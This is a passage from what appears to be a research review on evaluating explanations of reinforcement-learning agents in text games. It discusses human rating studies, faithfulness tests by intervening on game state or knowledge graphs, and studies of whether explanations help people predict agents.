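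Hiding the decision from the explainer stops it from repeating that decision, but it can still infer the decision and generate an argument for it. A persuasive hint gets the same reward as the true reason. The training therefore favours explanations that let a reader predict the agent, which is useful, but it doesn't ensure that they describe what the agent computed.

*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a language-model agent choose a written rule, then choose an action, then write an explanation that refers to the rule. The method was designed for resource allocation, not games. A language-model judge rewards rules that are detailed enough for someone to infer the best action. Because the rule comes before the action, it more plausibly influenced the action than a reason written afterwards. However, the agent also sees the full description of the situation when it acts, so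 it can choose an action for other reasons, much as HEX-RL's policy can bypass its weighted facts.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct check. Its system summarizes saved play in statements of the form "the agent does this when one feature is low and another is high". It then turns the statements back into rules and measures how often the rules give the same action as the agent and how well they perform when they control the agent. It also counts situations that no statement covers and conditions that appear under more than one action.

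They use templates for the final wording because the three language models they tried left out information and made mistakes. They tested the rules on three standard environments and a telecoms problem, and report that the rules perform satisfactorily on certain tasks. A set of statements that can't reproduce an agent's behaviour is clearly missing something, though one that does could still differ from the agent's computation.

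### Using these methods in text games

Decision trees and rules of this kind need a fixed list of features, such as whether there is a ghost to the south, but a text game provides only descriptions. One option would be to use the triples in a knowledge graph as features, so that a path through the tree might include "the player has the lamp" and "the trap door is open". None of the studies above tries this. The tree would inherit any mistakes in the graph, such as HEX-RL's false fact about the bottle.

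The number of possible commands is another obstacle. A Pacman tree chooses among only four moves, yet its choice differs from the policy's 22% of the time. A tree for *Zork I* would have to imitate choices among many more commands, some of which the agent types only once in hundreds of games. It would probably do worst on rare or odd moves, such as dropping the painting. If researchers kept the rule that the tree and the policy must agree, the moves that most need an explanation would be the least likely to get one.

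## What do people's ratings of explanations measure?

Several participants in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 study liked explanations that they themselves said didn't fit the agent. Even so, readers' ratings are the main evidence for the quality of HEX-RL's explanations. Peng and colleagues ran three human studies, on explanations of single steps, explanations of whole sequences, and the filters that choose which steps a sequence explanation includes. They adapted their questions from an earlier study of the arcade game *Frogger*, in which participants also wrote what they liked and disliked.

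### Rating reasons for a frog's moves

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the hand-written grammar of the first rationalization system with players' spoken explanations. Sixty people played *Frogger*, and the game paused for 10 seconds after each move so they could say why they had made it. The researchers trained an encoder-decoder network on the resulting set of over 2,000 explained moves. One version received only a 7-by-7 window around the frog, and the other received the whole board. For a step to the right, the narrow version's reason was that there were cars to the left and in front, while the whole-board version's was that the frog would be nearer the centre, with more time to react to a car from either side.

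In the first of two studies, 128 people each watched five videos of single moves. Each video came with three reasons: one from the network, one that three researchers had agreed was the best human explanation, and one picked at random from the human explanations. Participants rated each reason on four statements and explained their ratings in writing. Half of them rated reasons from the narrow version of the network, and half rated reasons from the whole-board version.

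The network's reasons scored significantly higher than the random ones on all four statements, and lower than the best human ones. Random reasons are easy to beat, as Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge. The human reasons also scored lower when shown next to whole-board reasons than next to narrow ones. People were probably rating the reasons relative to each other, so an average score means little unless we know which other reasons they saw.

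The researchers used the written comments to identify five things that people valued: a correct description of the situation, clear language, knowledge of the game's rules, reasons they could relate to, and planning ahead. People disagreed most about what makes an explanation seem human. Some took typos as a sign of a human author, while others thought that only a human could write without errors. One participant judged understandability by asking, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" Someone using that test would give a lower rating to an accurate explanation if the agent didn't play like a person.

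In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions of the network. The whole-board reasons made 48 of them more confident in the agent's ability, and the narrow ones did so for 15. Participants liked that the whole-board reasons seemed to show more planning ahead. But both sets of reasons accompanied the same moves, so the difference in confidence came from the wording. Human players had made those moves, so the reasons could not describe an agent's decisions.

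Participants also said which style they would want from a companion robot that had made a mistake. Of the 63 who stated a preference, 46 chose the whole-board style, and one said it would help them find and fix the fault in the robot's reasoning. But a rationale can't be relied on to help people find such faults. In Communications of the ACM, the commentator Chai describes the rationales as justifications that people can understand but that don't try to explain the underlying decision process.

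### The wording of the questions

The table compares the statements from *Frogger* with those Peng and colleagues used for HEX-RL. In the single-step study, participants chose between two explanations. For the other two columns, participants rated each explanation on a five-point agreement scale.

| Dimension | *Frogger* | HEX-RL, single steps | HEX-RL, whole sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The rationale makes me confident in the character's ability to do its task | "Which explanation makes you more confident that the agent made the right choice?" | I am confident "that I can get the same score as the agent" by following the explanation |
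| Human-likeness | "This rationale looks like it was made by a human" | "Which explanation expresses more human-like thinking on the action choice?" | The explanation looks as if a human made it |
| Understandability | "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did" | "Which explanation makes you understand why the agent made the choice?" | "This explanation is easy to understand" |
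| Adequate justification | "This rationale adequately justifies the action taken" | – | – |
| Goal context | – | – | Knowing the goal, I can see the reason for "this particular sequence of actions" |
| Readability | – | – | "This explanation is easy to read" |

In the first column, "confidence" means confidence in the player's ability; in the second, in one particular choice; and in the third, in the rater's own chance of matching the agent's score. Peng and colleagues describe the sequence study as reusing the measures from the single-step study, but a rater could easily answer the two studies' confidence questions differently. For example, a clear list of commands would let anybody repeat the agent's score, even if the agent had chosen badly.

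The meaning of "understandability" also changes. In the first two columns it means understanding why the agent acted, and in the last it means finding the text easy to follow. Goal context is therefore the only one of the five sequence statements about the agent's reasons. Gyevnar and Towers warn that such ratings may depend on how individual questions are phrased, so scores under the same label in different studies aren't directly comparable.

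### Choosing between explanations of one step

For the single-step study, Peng and colleagues recruited 40 people through a crowdsourcing platform. Each person read 10 pairs of explanations, drawn at random from a pool of 60 pairs from *Zork I*, *Library* and *Balances*. One explanation in each pair came from HEX-RL's knowledge graph and the other from the baseline, which quotes the game's text. This gave 400 choices on each question, with an average of about 6.7 per pair and a minimum of five.

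Participants preferred HEX-RL's explanations on all three questions, and each result was significant at *p* < 0.05. Peng and colleagues describe the agreement between raters as fair, meaning a kappa above 0.2. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often raters agreed and *p*ₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.2 means they agreed 60% of the time. So although the overall preference is clear, raters often disagreed about individual pairs. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper about language models that explain their own answers, argues that evaluations should allow for several valid explanations when a task is ambiguous or subjective.

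In one screen printed in the study, the agent is in a ramshackle hut in *Balances*, and its command is "examine furniture". People chose between two explanations of this command. The first consists of three fragments: "furniture is matchwood", "silver coin" and "frotz spell". The second is "I am in the Ramshackle Hut now. I have furniture. furniture is interactable."

The second explanation is easier to follow, but it is wrong about what the player is carrying, which is a spell book, a coin and a burin (an engraving tool), but no furniture. Neither explanation gives a good reason to examine the furniture. Participants still had to pick one, so a win for HEX-RL means only that its explanation seemed better than the baseline's, which may have been very poor.

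Participants' comments suggest why most preferred HEX-RL. Those who rejected the baseline called its explanations relatively incoherent. The minority who preferred the baseline found its explanations intuitive and HEX-RL's robotic. This minority was slightly larger on the question about human-likeness than on the other two, which makes sense because a human wrote the baseline's words, though they often don't fit the action.

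### Rating explanations of a whole sequence

The second study compared immediate explanations with temporally extended ones. Participants read a full transcript with an immediate explanation at every step and a summary of the game's goal, and rated the five statements from 1 to 5. They then read the temporally extended explanation of the same game and rated the statements again. At least five people rated each explanation, but Peng and colleagues don't give the total number of participants.

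Only the ratings for goal context differed significantly, and they were higher for the temporally extended explanations (*p* < 0.05). Most participants said that a condensed account of the important steps made the agent's goals easier to understand than an explanation of every step. Participants knew the goal in both conditions, so the difference must come from the form of the explanation or some other feature of the study, rather than from learning the goal.

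One such feature is that everybody read the temporally extended explanation second, after working through the full game. The same text might have scored lower with people who were new to the transcript. Showing half the participants the extended explanation first would have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of a second reading.

Length is another possible cause, since the extended explanation of taking the egg has two commands and the full transcript has five. Any shortened version might make the goal easier to see, even one that kept the wrong steps. To show that HEX-RL's choice of steps mattered, Peng and colleagues would need to compare it with a random selection of the same length.

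Testing five statements also raises the risk of a false positive. If the two kinds of explanation were equally good and the five tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one result with *p* < 0.05. Peng and colleagues had set out to test whether the longer view helps people understand actions in light of the goal, and the significant result is on that question, which makes this risk less worrying.

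They also conclude from the other four statements that the two kinds of explanation are equally coherent. This conclusion is weaker, because a small study can miss a difference that exists. To support it, they would need to report how large a difference their study could have detected.

Reading the transcript first could also keep participants from noticing omissions. Peng and colleagues say they chose their printed examples from explanations that participants rated highly or poorly, and the successes include the *Library* explanation, which leaves out unlocking the door. Participants had just read about this step in the transcript, so they could fill the gap from memory, but a newcomer who read only the explanation could not.

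### Comparing the filters

In the third study, Peng and colleagues tested the filters by asking 30 people to compare pairs of explanations on the same three dimensions as in the single-step study.

| Comparison | Confidence | Human-likeness | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian filter alone, or with the language-model filter added | Two filters | No significant difference | Two filters |
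| Those two filters, or with the semantic filter added | Three filters | Three filters | Three filters |

The significant results are at *p* < 0.05, and the highest agreement that Peng and colleagues report is again fair. Surprisingly, human-likeness is the one dimension on which CALM, the language model trained on human play, made no significant difference.

Their comparisons don't establish their conclusion that all three filters are necessary for coherent explanations. Every version included the Bayesian filter, and none used the Bayesian and semantic filters without CALM. Each added filter can only remove steps, so part of the preference could again be for shorter explanations.

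### One impression or several?

Peng and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to their questions correlated. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations, which, like Kendall's τ, have a maximum of 1. All are significant at *p* < 0.01.

| Pair of questions | Single steps | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and human-likeness | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Confidence and understandability | 0.70 | 0.86 |
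| Human-likeness and understandability | 0.89 | 0.90 |

These correlations are high for qualities that are supposed to differ. An explanation can sound robotic and still make a choice clear, for example. The simplest interpretation is that participants formed one general impression of each explanation and used it to answer all three questions. If so, higher ratings on all three are closer to one result than to three separate ones.

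Another possibility is that the qualities really go together in these explanations. The baseline's irrelevant fragments are hard to understand, don't resemble human reasoning and inspire no confidence. The correlations can't distinguish between these two accounts. A better test would include explanations that are strong on one quality and weak on another, such as a fluent sentence about the wrong object.

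There is also some evidence that the ratings don't all reflect a single impression. The language-model filter affected two of the three dimensions, and only goal context changed significantly among the five sequence ratings. This suggests that people can separate the qualities when the questions and explanations give them reason to, though finding a significant change in one rating and not in another is weak evidence by itself.

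### What the raters couldn't see

Both versions of the HEX-RL paper conclude from the single-step study that the knowledge graph makes explanations slightly less human-like. One version says the explanations gain "much greater overall understandability", while the conference version says they become much more coherent and accurate. The stated aim of the sequence study also differs. In the first version it is to inform people better about the agent's actions, and in the conference version it is "explanation accuracy" in the context of the agent's goals. Both versions base these claims on the same studies, and none of the study questions is about what drove the agent's choice.

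Participants couldn't have judged whether the explanations gave the agent's real reasons. They saw only the game's text, the agent's command and the explanations, which the screen labelled as the agent's own account of why it acted. If somebody replaced HEX-RL with a different network that typed the same commands, and kept the old explanations, participants would see the same screens and have no reason to change their ratings, even if every explanation were now false. Even perfect agreement between raters wouldn't show that the explanations were true, because all the raters would lack the same information.

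Ratings could still be indirect evidence that a convincing explanation is true if agents usually acted for the reasons a sensible reader expects. But HEX-RL plays poorly, so there is little reason to assume that it acts for those reasons.

Researchers often use the term "plausibility" for the quality that readers judge. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct or reflects the model's reasoning. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects that reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes from a manual analysis of language models' written reasoning that improving one of these qualities may not improve the other, though the paper measures faithfulness only indirectly.

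Raters can check some of an explanation's claims when they have a record of the agent's run. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), people judge explanations by comparing them with an annotated log of the run. A similar log for HEX-RL could include the knowledge graph at each step, so participants could have checked whether "I have furniture" was among the agent's stored facts. They still couldn't have told whether that fact influenced the command, because that requires a test on the network itself.

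### Confidence in a bad move

In the single-step study's confidence question, an explanation scores higher if it makes people surer that the agent chose correctly. This works only when the agent did choose correctly. When HEX-RL types "go west" in the rare books room, where the text mentions no western exit, a good explanation should make readers less confident. If the agent had picked the command at random, an accurate explanation would score lower than almost any invented one.

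The same problem arises outside games. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI, cites Lakkaraju and Bastani for the point that plausible but incorrect reasons can manipulate trust. People's certainty is not a safe guide either. In the fact-checking experiments of *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants were overconfident in their wrong judgements.

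Explanations don't always have this effect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested explanations of an AI's route through a maze. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the explanation highlighted where the route went through a wall. An explanation of "go west" could do something similar by showing that the agent's graph contained a westward exit that doesn't exist. This helpful explanation would count as a failure on the confidence question.

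A fairer version would use moves that researchers already know to be good or bad, and give explanations higher scores for raising confidence in the good moves and lowering it in the bad ones. Peng and colleagues don't report separating good moves from bad ones.

### What readers can judge

Ratings do measure coherence, because an explanation is coherent only if readers can follow it. A handful of readers can show that "silver coin" and "frotz spell" make a confusing reason for examining furniture, which no measurement of the network could show. The single-step study is therefore good evidence that HEX-RL's explanations are more coherent than the baseline's, even though agreement between raters was only fair.

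Readers can also catch some false statements. In the *Frogger* study, the random reasons were human speech, so they should have sounded as natural as the best ones, but participants rated them lower. One participant complained that the random and narrow-view reasons mentioned an object that wasn't there or got the order of events wrong. Ratings can therefore reflect whether an explanation is true of the game, if the rater can see the relevant part of the game and checks the explanation against it.

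Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to rely more on what people do with an explanation, but they still recommend collecting opinions. Opinions may affect whether people adopt a system, and researchers can compare them with performance. If the people who feel most confident also predict the agent best, their confidence is well placed. If not, the explanation may have given them strong false beliefs and left them worse off than people who had no explanation.

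They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation. None of the HEX-RL studies had one, so we can't tell from the results whether the explanations were better than no explanation. For the sequence study, the natural comparison would be the bare transcript, because HEX-RL's sequence explanations are themselves shortened transcripts and readers may have worked out the reasons from the game's text.

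Goal context is the most informative of the HEX-RL ratings because it concerns the agent's reasons for a whole sequence and showed a difference that the other statements did not. But it measures whether people feel they understand, and they may be mistaken. Participants already had to summarize a transcript, and scoring such summaries after each kind of explanation, for example on whether they mention that the agent needed the key, would have shown what people understood about the game.

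## How can the accuracy of an explanation be tested?

A reader can't tell from an explanation alone whether it gives the real reason for an agent's command. Researchers can learn more by changing the text the agent reads and observing what it does. In an extreme version of this approach, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, hid the meaning of every word in 12 Jericho games. Their agent scored about as well as one given the original text.

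### Playing with meaningless codes

Yao and colleagues started from DRRN, which estimates a Q-value for each valid command. It has one trained encoder for the text on the screen and another for the commands. Texts that differ by one word usually get similar vectors, and therefore similar Q-values.

They then replaced both encoders with a hash function, which turns any text into a number. The number sets the starting point of a random-number generator, which produces the vector. For example, a description of the living room in *Zork I* becomes 0x103b and the command "open trap" becomes 0x16bb. Changing a single word gives an unrelated vector, and training can't adjust the vectors, so the agent has to rely on memory.

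Another version read the commands normally but saw the name of its location instead of the full description. Every version trained for 100,000 steps, three times per game. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Maximum | Full text | Codes | Location name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentari | 70 | 26.5 | 51.9 | 21.7 |
| Library | 30 | 15.7 | 17 | 12.8 |
| Ludicorp | 150 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 11.6 |
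| Inhumane | 90 | 21.1 | 21.9 | 12.4 |
| Deephome | 300 | 57 | 58 | 8.5 |
| Detective | 360 | 290 | 290 | 86.3 |
| Zork I | 350 | 39.4 | 35.5 | 29 |
| Mean share of maximum, all 12 games | | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

In the five games not shown, codes and full text gave the same score. Nearly all of the codes' lead in the bottom row comes from *Pentari*, and without that game both averages are about 0.20. Yao and colleagues also ran each game once with random events that varied from one play to the next, and both agents averaged about 17% of the maximum. So the codes did as well as the text, but there is little reason to think they did better.

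The agent that saw only location names did much worse, so the full descriptions help. They seem to help mainly by letting the agent tell situations apart, which meaningless codes do just as well.

A good score is therefore no evidence that an agent uses the meanings of words. The claim that the ordinary DRRN understands that jewels are valuable may be as false as the same claim about the agent with codes. The experiment doesn't show whether it is, because two separately trained networks can reach the same score in different ways.

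A transfer test gives some further reason for doubt. Yao and colleagues kept the encoders from *Zork I* fixed and retrained the rest of the network on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. With random codes, the agent scored about 0.3 out of 7, the same as when it started from scratch. It did even worse with the ordinary DRRN's encoders, so what they had learned about words in *Zork I* did not help in its sequel. The agent scored about 1 with encoders from a version that had also learned to work out a command from the descriptions before and after it. This was more than any agent achieved after 100,000 steps on *Zork III* alone.

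### Where the wording helps

The 2022 follow-up by Gu and colleagues suggests that codes help when the current description leaves out something the agent needs, such as where it last saw the lantern, and that text encoders help when there are too many descriptions and commands to memorize separately.

Their own agent reads the text and also receives a code for its location and the latest description of every place it has visited. It averaged 0.36 of the maximum score over six games, against 0.28 for DRRN. Without its text encoders, the average fell to 0.21. Replacing the approximate code with the game's true internal state gave similar results (0.37 with the encoders and 0.22 without). The effect of removing the encoders varied widely between games, with the score falling from 51.2 to 4.1 points in *Zork I* but only from 288.8 to 281.3 in *Detective*.

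Gu and colleagues also explain why the 2021 agent did so well with codes. It had separate codes for the game's response, the inventory and the room, so two situations with the same inventory shared a code. With a single code for the whole state, even opening a window further produces an unrelated code.

This is good evidence that wording influences some agents, but weaker evidence that they understand the words. A text encoder gives similar vectors to descriptions that share most of their words, and an agent could benefit from that similarity without knowing what a lantern is for.

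Whether language models rely on the usual meanings of words seems to depend on the task. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-5.4-mini work out hidden rules in a text game, such as which weapon defeats which guardian. Replacing meaningful names with nonsense had minimal effect. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested models on predicting a game's state several moves ahead. They did best with the original words, worse with random strings, and worst with real words whose usual meanings conflicted with the rules.

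### Four tests

To check a particular explanation, researchers have to experiment on the trained agent that it describes. Text games allow at least four tests:

- Remove or alter the fact that the explanation cites, and see whether the agent still chooses the same command.
- Alter a fact that the explanation doesn't cite. This is a control, which shows how much the agent reacts to changes in general.
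- Compare a claimed dependency with the game's real rules.
- Replay the game without a step that the explanation presents as necessary.

Researchers also use controls to test explanations of other kinds of agent. *D'BEAST* (2026) attributes a driving agent's decisions to bad experiences in its training log. It tests whether a decision changes without the experiences used to explain it, but stays the same without an equal number of other bad experiences chosen at random.

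### A worked example

Up the tree in *Zork I*, HEX-RL explains "take egg" with "egg is interactable". To test whether this explanation is accurate, a researcher could delete the triple (egg, is, interactable) from the full knowledge graph and from the sub-graph of attributes, but leave the egg itself in both. Deleting the egg too would not test the explanation, because the graph mask prevents HEX-RL from naming an object that isn't in its graph. As a control, the researcher could restore the original graph and delete a similar fact about another object, such as (nest, is, interactable).

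HEX-RL chooses its commands partly at random, so the probability of "take egg" is a better measure than a single choice. The network computes one probability for the template "take _" and another for filling the blank with "egg", and their product is the probability of the command. Suppose this is 0.80 when nothing has changed. The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers.

| Without the cited fact | Without the uncited fact | Interpretation |
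|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.78 | The cited fact influenced the choice |
| 0.79 | 0.78 | The cited fact had little influence, or other facts made up for its absence |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | Both facts matter, or the agent reacts to any change |
| 0.79 | 0.30 | The explanation left out a fact that mattered |

One position isn't enough to judge a method, so the researcher could repeat the test at 100 saved steps, each time comparing the effect of removing the cited fact with that of removing a randomly chosen uncited one. If HEX-RL picked its facts at random, removing the cited fact should have the larger effect in about 50 cases. A result of 85 would be strong evidence that it tends to pick influential facts. To support Peng and colleagues' stronger claim that HEX-RL cites the facts that "most influenced" its choice, the researcher would have to remove every other fact in turn and compare the effects.

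A related test checks for omissions. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) inserts an adjective or adverb into a language model's input, and counts the model's new explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the inserted word. A text-game version might change "brass lantern" to "rusty brass lantern". HEX-RL would probably often fail, because its templates can mention rust only if ALBERT has extracted it as an attribute.

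### States the agent has never met

Without a control, this test can be badly misleading for the agent with codes. If we delete the words about jewels from the description of the egg, the whole description gets a new code and the agent will probably do something else. It would look as though the agent had wanted the jewels. A control that deletes the words about the egg's delicate clasp instead would reveal the mistake, because it would have the same effect.

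This agent would also be useful for checking the test itself, since we know that meaning plays no part in its choices. If the results indicate that the agent values jewels, the test is faulty.

Trained encoders can also behave oddly with unfamiliar input. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), a study of saliency maps, recommends changing the game's state instead of the image the agent sees. The game then produces an image that fits its new state. In a text game, a researcher could type "drop lantern" on the agent's behalf instead of deleting the lantern from its inventory text.

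This solution has a problem that Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention, in which the researcher accidentally changes other things that matter. Dropping the lantern, for example, also changes the room description and uses up a turn. The problem is worst for explanations such as "I am in the Rare Books now", because the researcher would have to test that fact by moving the agent to another room, which would also change the exits and the objects within reach.

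An agent's memory can also interfere with these tests. HEX-RL's text encoder passes information from each step to the next, so a fact the researcher deletes may still influence the agent through what it read earlier. The safest approach is to return to a point before the agent learned the fact. Jericho can restore the game's position, but the researcher must also restore the network's memory. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey that covers similar tests on language-model agents, warns that a text history may not be enough to reconstruct a state, and that researchers may need snapshots of the environment and the random seeds.

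### When two facts work together

Removing one fact at a time can give misleading results even if the agent handles the change well. Suppose two facts are relevant to taking the egg: it is interactable, and it is a treasure. The table shows invented probabilities of "take egg" for two agents.

| | Either fact is enough | Both facts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts present | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One fact removed | 0.80 | 0.10 |
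| Both facts removed | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When either fact is enough, removing only one has no effect, so each looks irrelevant. When both are needed, removing either one lowers the probability by 0.70. Adding the two effects gives 1.40, twice the effect of removing both.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses the same problem for steps that jointly cause a language-model agent to fail. It uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added or removed. In the example, a fact has an effect of 0 in one order and 0.70 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.35. This divides the credit fairly, but the value is the same whether the agent needed both facts or could have managed with one, so an accurate explanation would also have to make clear which was the case. The number of combinations doubles with each added fact, so for a large graph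 researchers would have to test a sample.

Shah tested the method on artificial processes with known causes. In one, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step a score near zero. The scores totaled 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

### Replaying the game

Researchers can use the game itself to test many of the claims in HEX-RL's sequence explanations about which steps a later step depends on. In *Library*, for example, HEX-RL's explanation for taking the book leaves out unlocking the door to the rare books room. A researcher could restore the position in front of the locked door, skip the unlocking command and type the rest. If the player can't get in, the explanation has omitted a necessary step.

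That replay keeps all the later commands fixed, so it tests only the game's rules. To learn about the agent, the researcher has to let it choose its own commands after the change. Suppose the explanation for taking the lamp in *Zork I* is that the agent will need it in the dark cellar. The researcher could stop the agent from picking up the lamp the first time and then let it play on. The explanation becomes more plausible if the agent usually goes back for the lamp before entering the cellar, and loses most of its support if the agent goes straight down.

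The agent's random choices complicate this replay. Shah therefore uses a baseline that only redraws the agent's choice at one step and then lets it play on, repeated many times. But redrawing an early choice also redraws every later one. If the agent dies in the cellar, redrawing "open mailbox" might appear to save it in some replays only because it happened to take the lamp later. To address this, Shah looks for the last step at which a new choice still makes a significant difference. For an agent without a lamp, this would probably be going down to the cellar, because the trap door shuts behind it.

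Checking an explanation against the game's rules can't establish an agent's reasons, because the rules are the same whichever agent is playing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about descriptions of a network's internal states. A description can contain enough information to identify the right state and still be wrong about what that state does. Testing a claim about what a state does requires changing the state and observing how the network responds.

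### What happened to claims based on saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over an agent's view of a game. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had any further experimental evidence.

The researchers then tested three explanations of their own on agents playing Atari games. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and agents are reputed to aim at gaps in the wall. The map highlighted such a gap. But when the researchers moved the whole wall sideways, the highlighting became weaker in one direction and stronger in the other, so it depended on location as well as on the gap. The map is therefore not good evidence that the agent aims at gaps, though the agent may still do so.

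The other two tests used *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*. The maps often highlighted the score display, which suggested that the agent used the score to track where it was in the game. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it constant or resetting it every few steps. The agent's rewards changed by different amounts, while the highlighting stayed much the same. The score display affected the agent's play, but the maps gave almost no indication of how much.

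The researchers had also noticed that enemies seemed to be highlighted when they came close. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on the highlighting.

HEX-RL's attention weights could fail in the same ways, especially given the broader dispute over whether attention explains a network's output.

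### Testing explanations written in English

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) did the closest recent work to a test of HEX-RL in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They explain agents that play *Crafter*, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. They trained three agents with different preferences: one looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters.

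A language model drafts an explanation and splits it into claims. It then tests the doubtful claims by editing the game state and running the agent's policy on the result. For example, if one claim is that the agent makes a stone pickaxe because it wants iron, the model might remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. Each test corroborates the claim, refutes it or is inconclusive. Tests whose edits produce an impossible state count as inconclusive. The model then rewrites the explanation without the refuted claims.

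The researchers score an explanation by having the same language model use it to predict what the agent would do in five edited states, then running the agent to check. Explanations with tested claims scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative. When the model reflected on its draft and rewrote it without testing its claims, the score was 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests. Untested drafts scored 0.17, even though they received 0.99 for fluency on another automatic rating.

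The score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true. Each explanation determines its own tests, so the tests for a cautious explanation may be easier. Kim and colleagues also count a claim as refuted if removing the cited feature leaves the action unchanged. When either of two features would be enough to produce the action, this rule could reject a claim about a feature that did contribute to the choice.

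In a separate experiment on medical, criminal-justice and credit data, a language model with no access to the systems it was explaining scored 0.74, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The systems mostly behaved as a sensible person would expect, so general knowledge was enough to predict them. When the researchers removed each system's most important feature and retrained it, the language model's score fell (to 0.60 in the paper's table, but 0.68 in its text). A language model with good knowledge of *Zork I* could similarly predict what a sensible agent would do without any information about that agent. A good test should therefore include agents that play oddly, such as the DRRN that put down its painting.

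### No tests yet on text-game explanations

Peng and colleagues used human ratings to judge HEX-RL's explanations. No published study seems to have run any of these interventions on explanations of text-game play. Yao and colleagues changed the games' text, but they did so to study the agents, which gave no explanations.

Such a test would be harder than in *Crafter*, where the state consists of 104 named features that a researcher can edit directly. In HEX-RL, the same fact may be in the room description, the full graph, a sub-graph and the network's memory. I would start with attributes such as "interactable", which the game's text doesn't usually state, so most of the editing would be in the graph. Peng and colleagues list a "graph dropout" setting of 0.2, which probably means that training hid parts of the graph's representation at random, so HEX-RL may cope with missing facts better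 than most agents.

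## Do explanations help people predict, follow or correct an agent?

An accurate explanation can still be useless to its reader. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give people a task and compare the results of those who had the explanation with those who didn't. The right task and comparison depend on what the explanation is for.

| Use | What participants do | What the control group sees |
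|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Say what the agent will do in a new situation | The same examples of play, without explanations |
| Following | Play the game themselves, guided by the explanation | The goal and the game's own text |
| Finding faults | Say what went wrong in a run | The same run, without explanations |

The experiments below used grid worlds, strategy games, a Minecraft-like world and social media feeds. None used a text game, so their results apply to text games only by analogy.

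### Predicting the next move

In Gyevnar and Towers' basic prediction test, a person sees a state *s* and an explanation *E* of the agent's policy in that state, then tries to pick the agent's action, *π*(*s*), from a list. In harder versions, the person must predict several actions in a row or identify the action that the agent rates worst.

A test of whether explanations help people predict an agent's actions is unfair if the explanation contains the answer. HEX-RL explains climbing the tree in *Zork I* with "Agent needs this action to: take egg at Up a tree", so a reader could predict the next command by copying "take egg". Researchers can avoid this problem by showing people explanations for some situations and testing them on others.

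*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) studied how well 124 people who had never taken an AI course could predict an agent's choices. Participants watched the agent play a simple strategy game that the researchers had built. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of the map. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did and, except in the control group, an explanation. One group's explanations were saliency maps, another's were reward bars, and a third group saw both.

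The reward bars show what the agent expects to gain or lose from an action. The agent learned a separate Q-value for each of six kinds of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or losing a friendly one, and chose the action with the highest total:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*꜀(*s*, *a*)

Here *c* is the kind of reward, and each *Q*꜀ has its own bar. To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, such as whether it was a friend or an enemy, and highlighted the objects whose changes affected the Q-values most.

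The explanations didn't consistently improve people's predictions. Anderson and colleagues don't report each group's overall accuracy because they think averaging over such different situations would cancel out the effects. At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to improve accuracy. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every group scored 25% or less, no better than guessing.

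At three points, the control group did best and the people with both kinds of explanation did worst. At one of them, a member of the control group got the right answer just by looking for the enemy with the lowest health. People with both kinds of explanation tried to take everything into account, and some complained that it was confusing. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

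Results were more positive for participants' mental models, meaning their understanding of how the agent worked. At the end, all participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, with small additions for subtle points and deductions for errors. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (*p* = 0.005). Reward bars seemed to matter more than saliency maps. People who saw the bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than those who didn't (*p* = 0.012), while the same comparison for the maps was not significant (*p* = 0.086).

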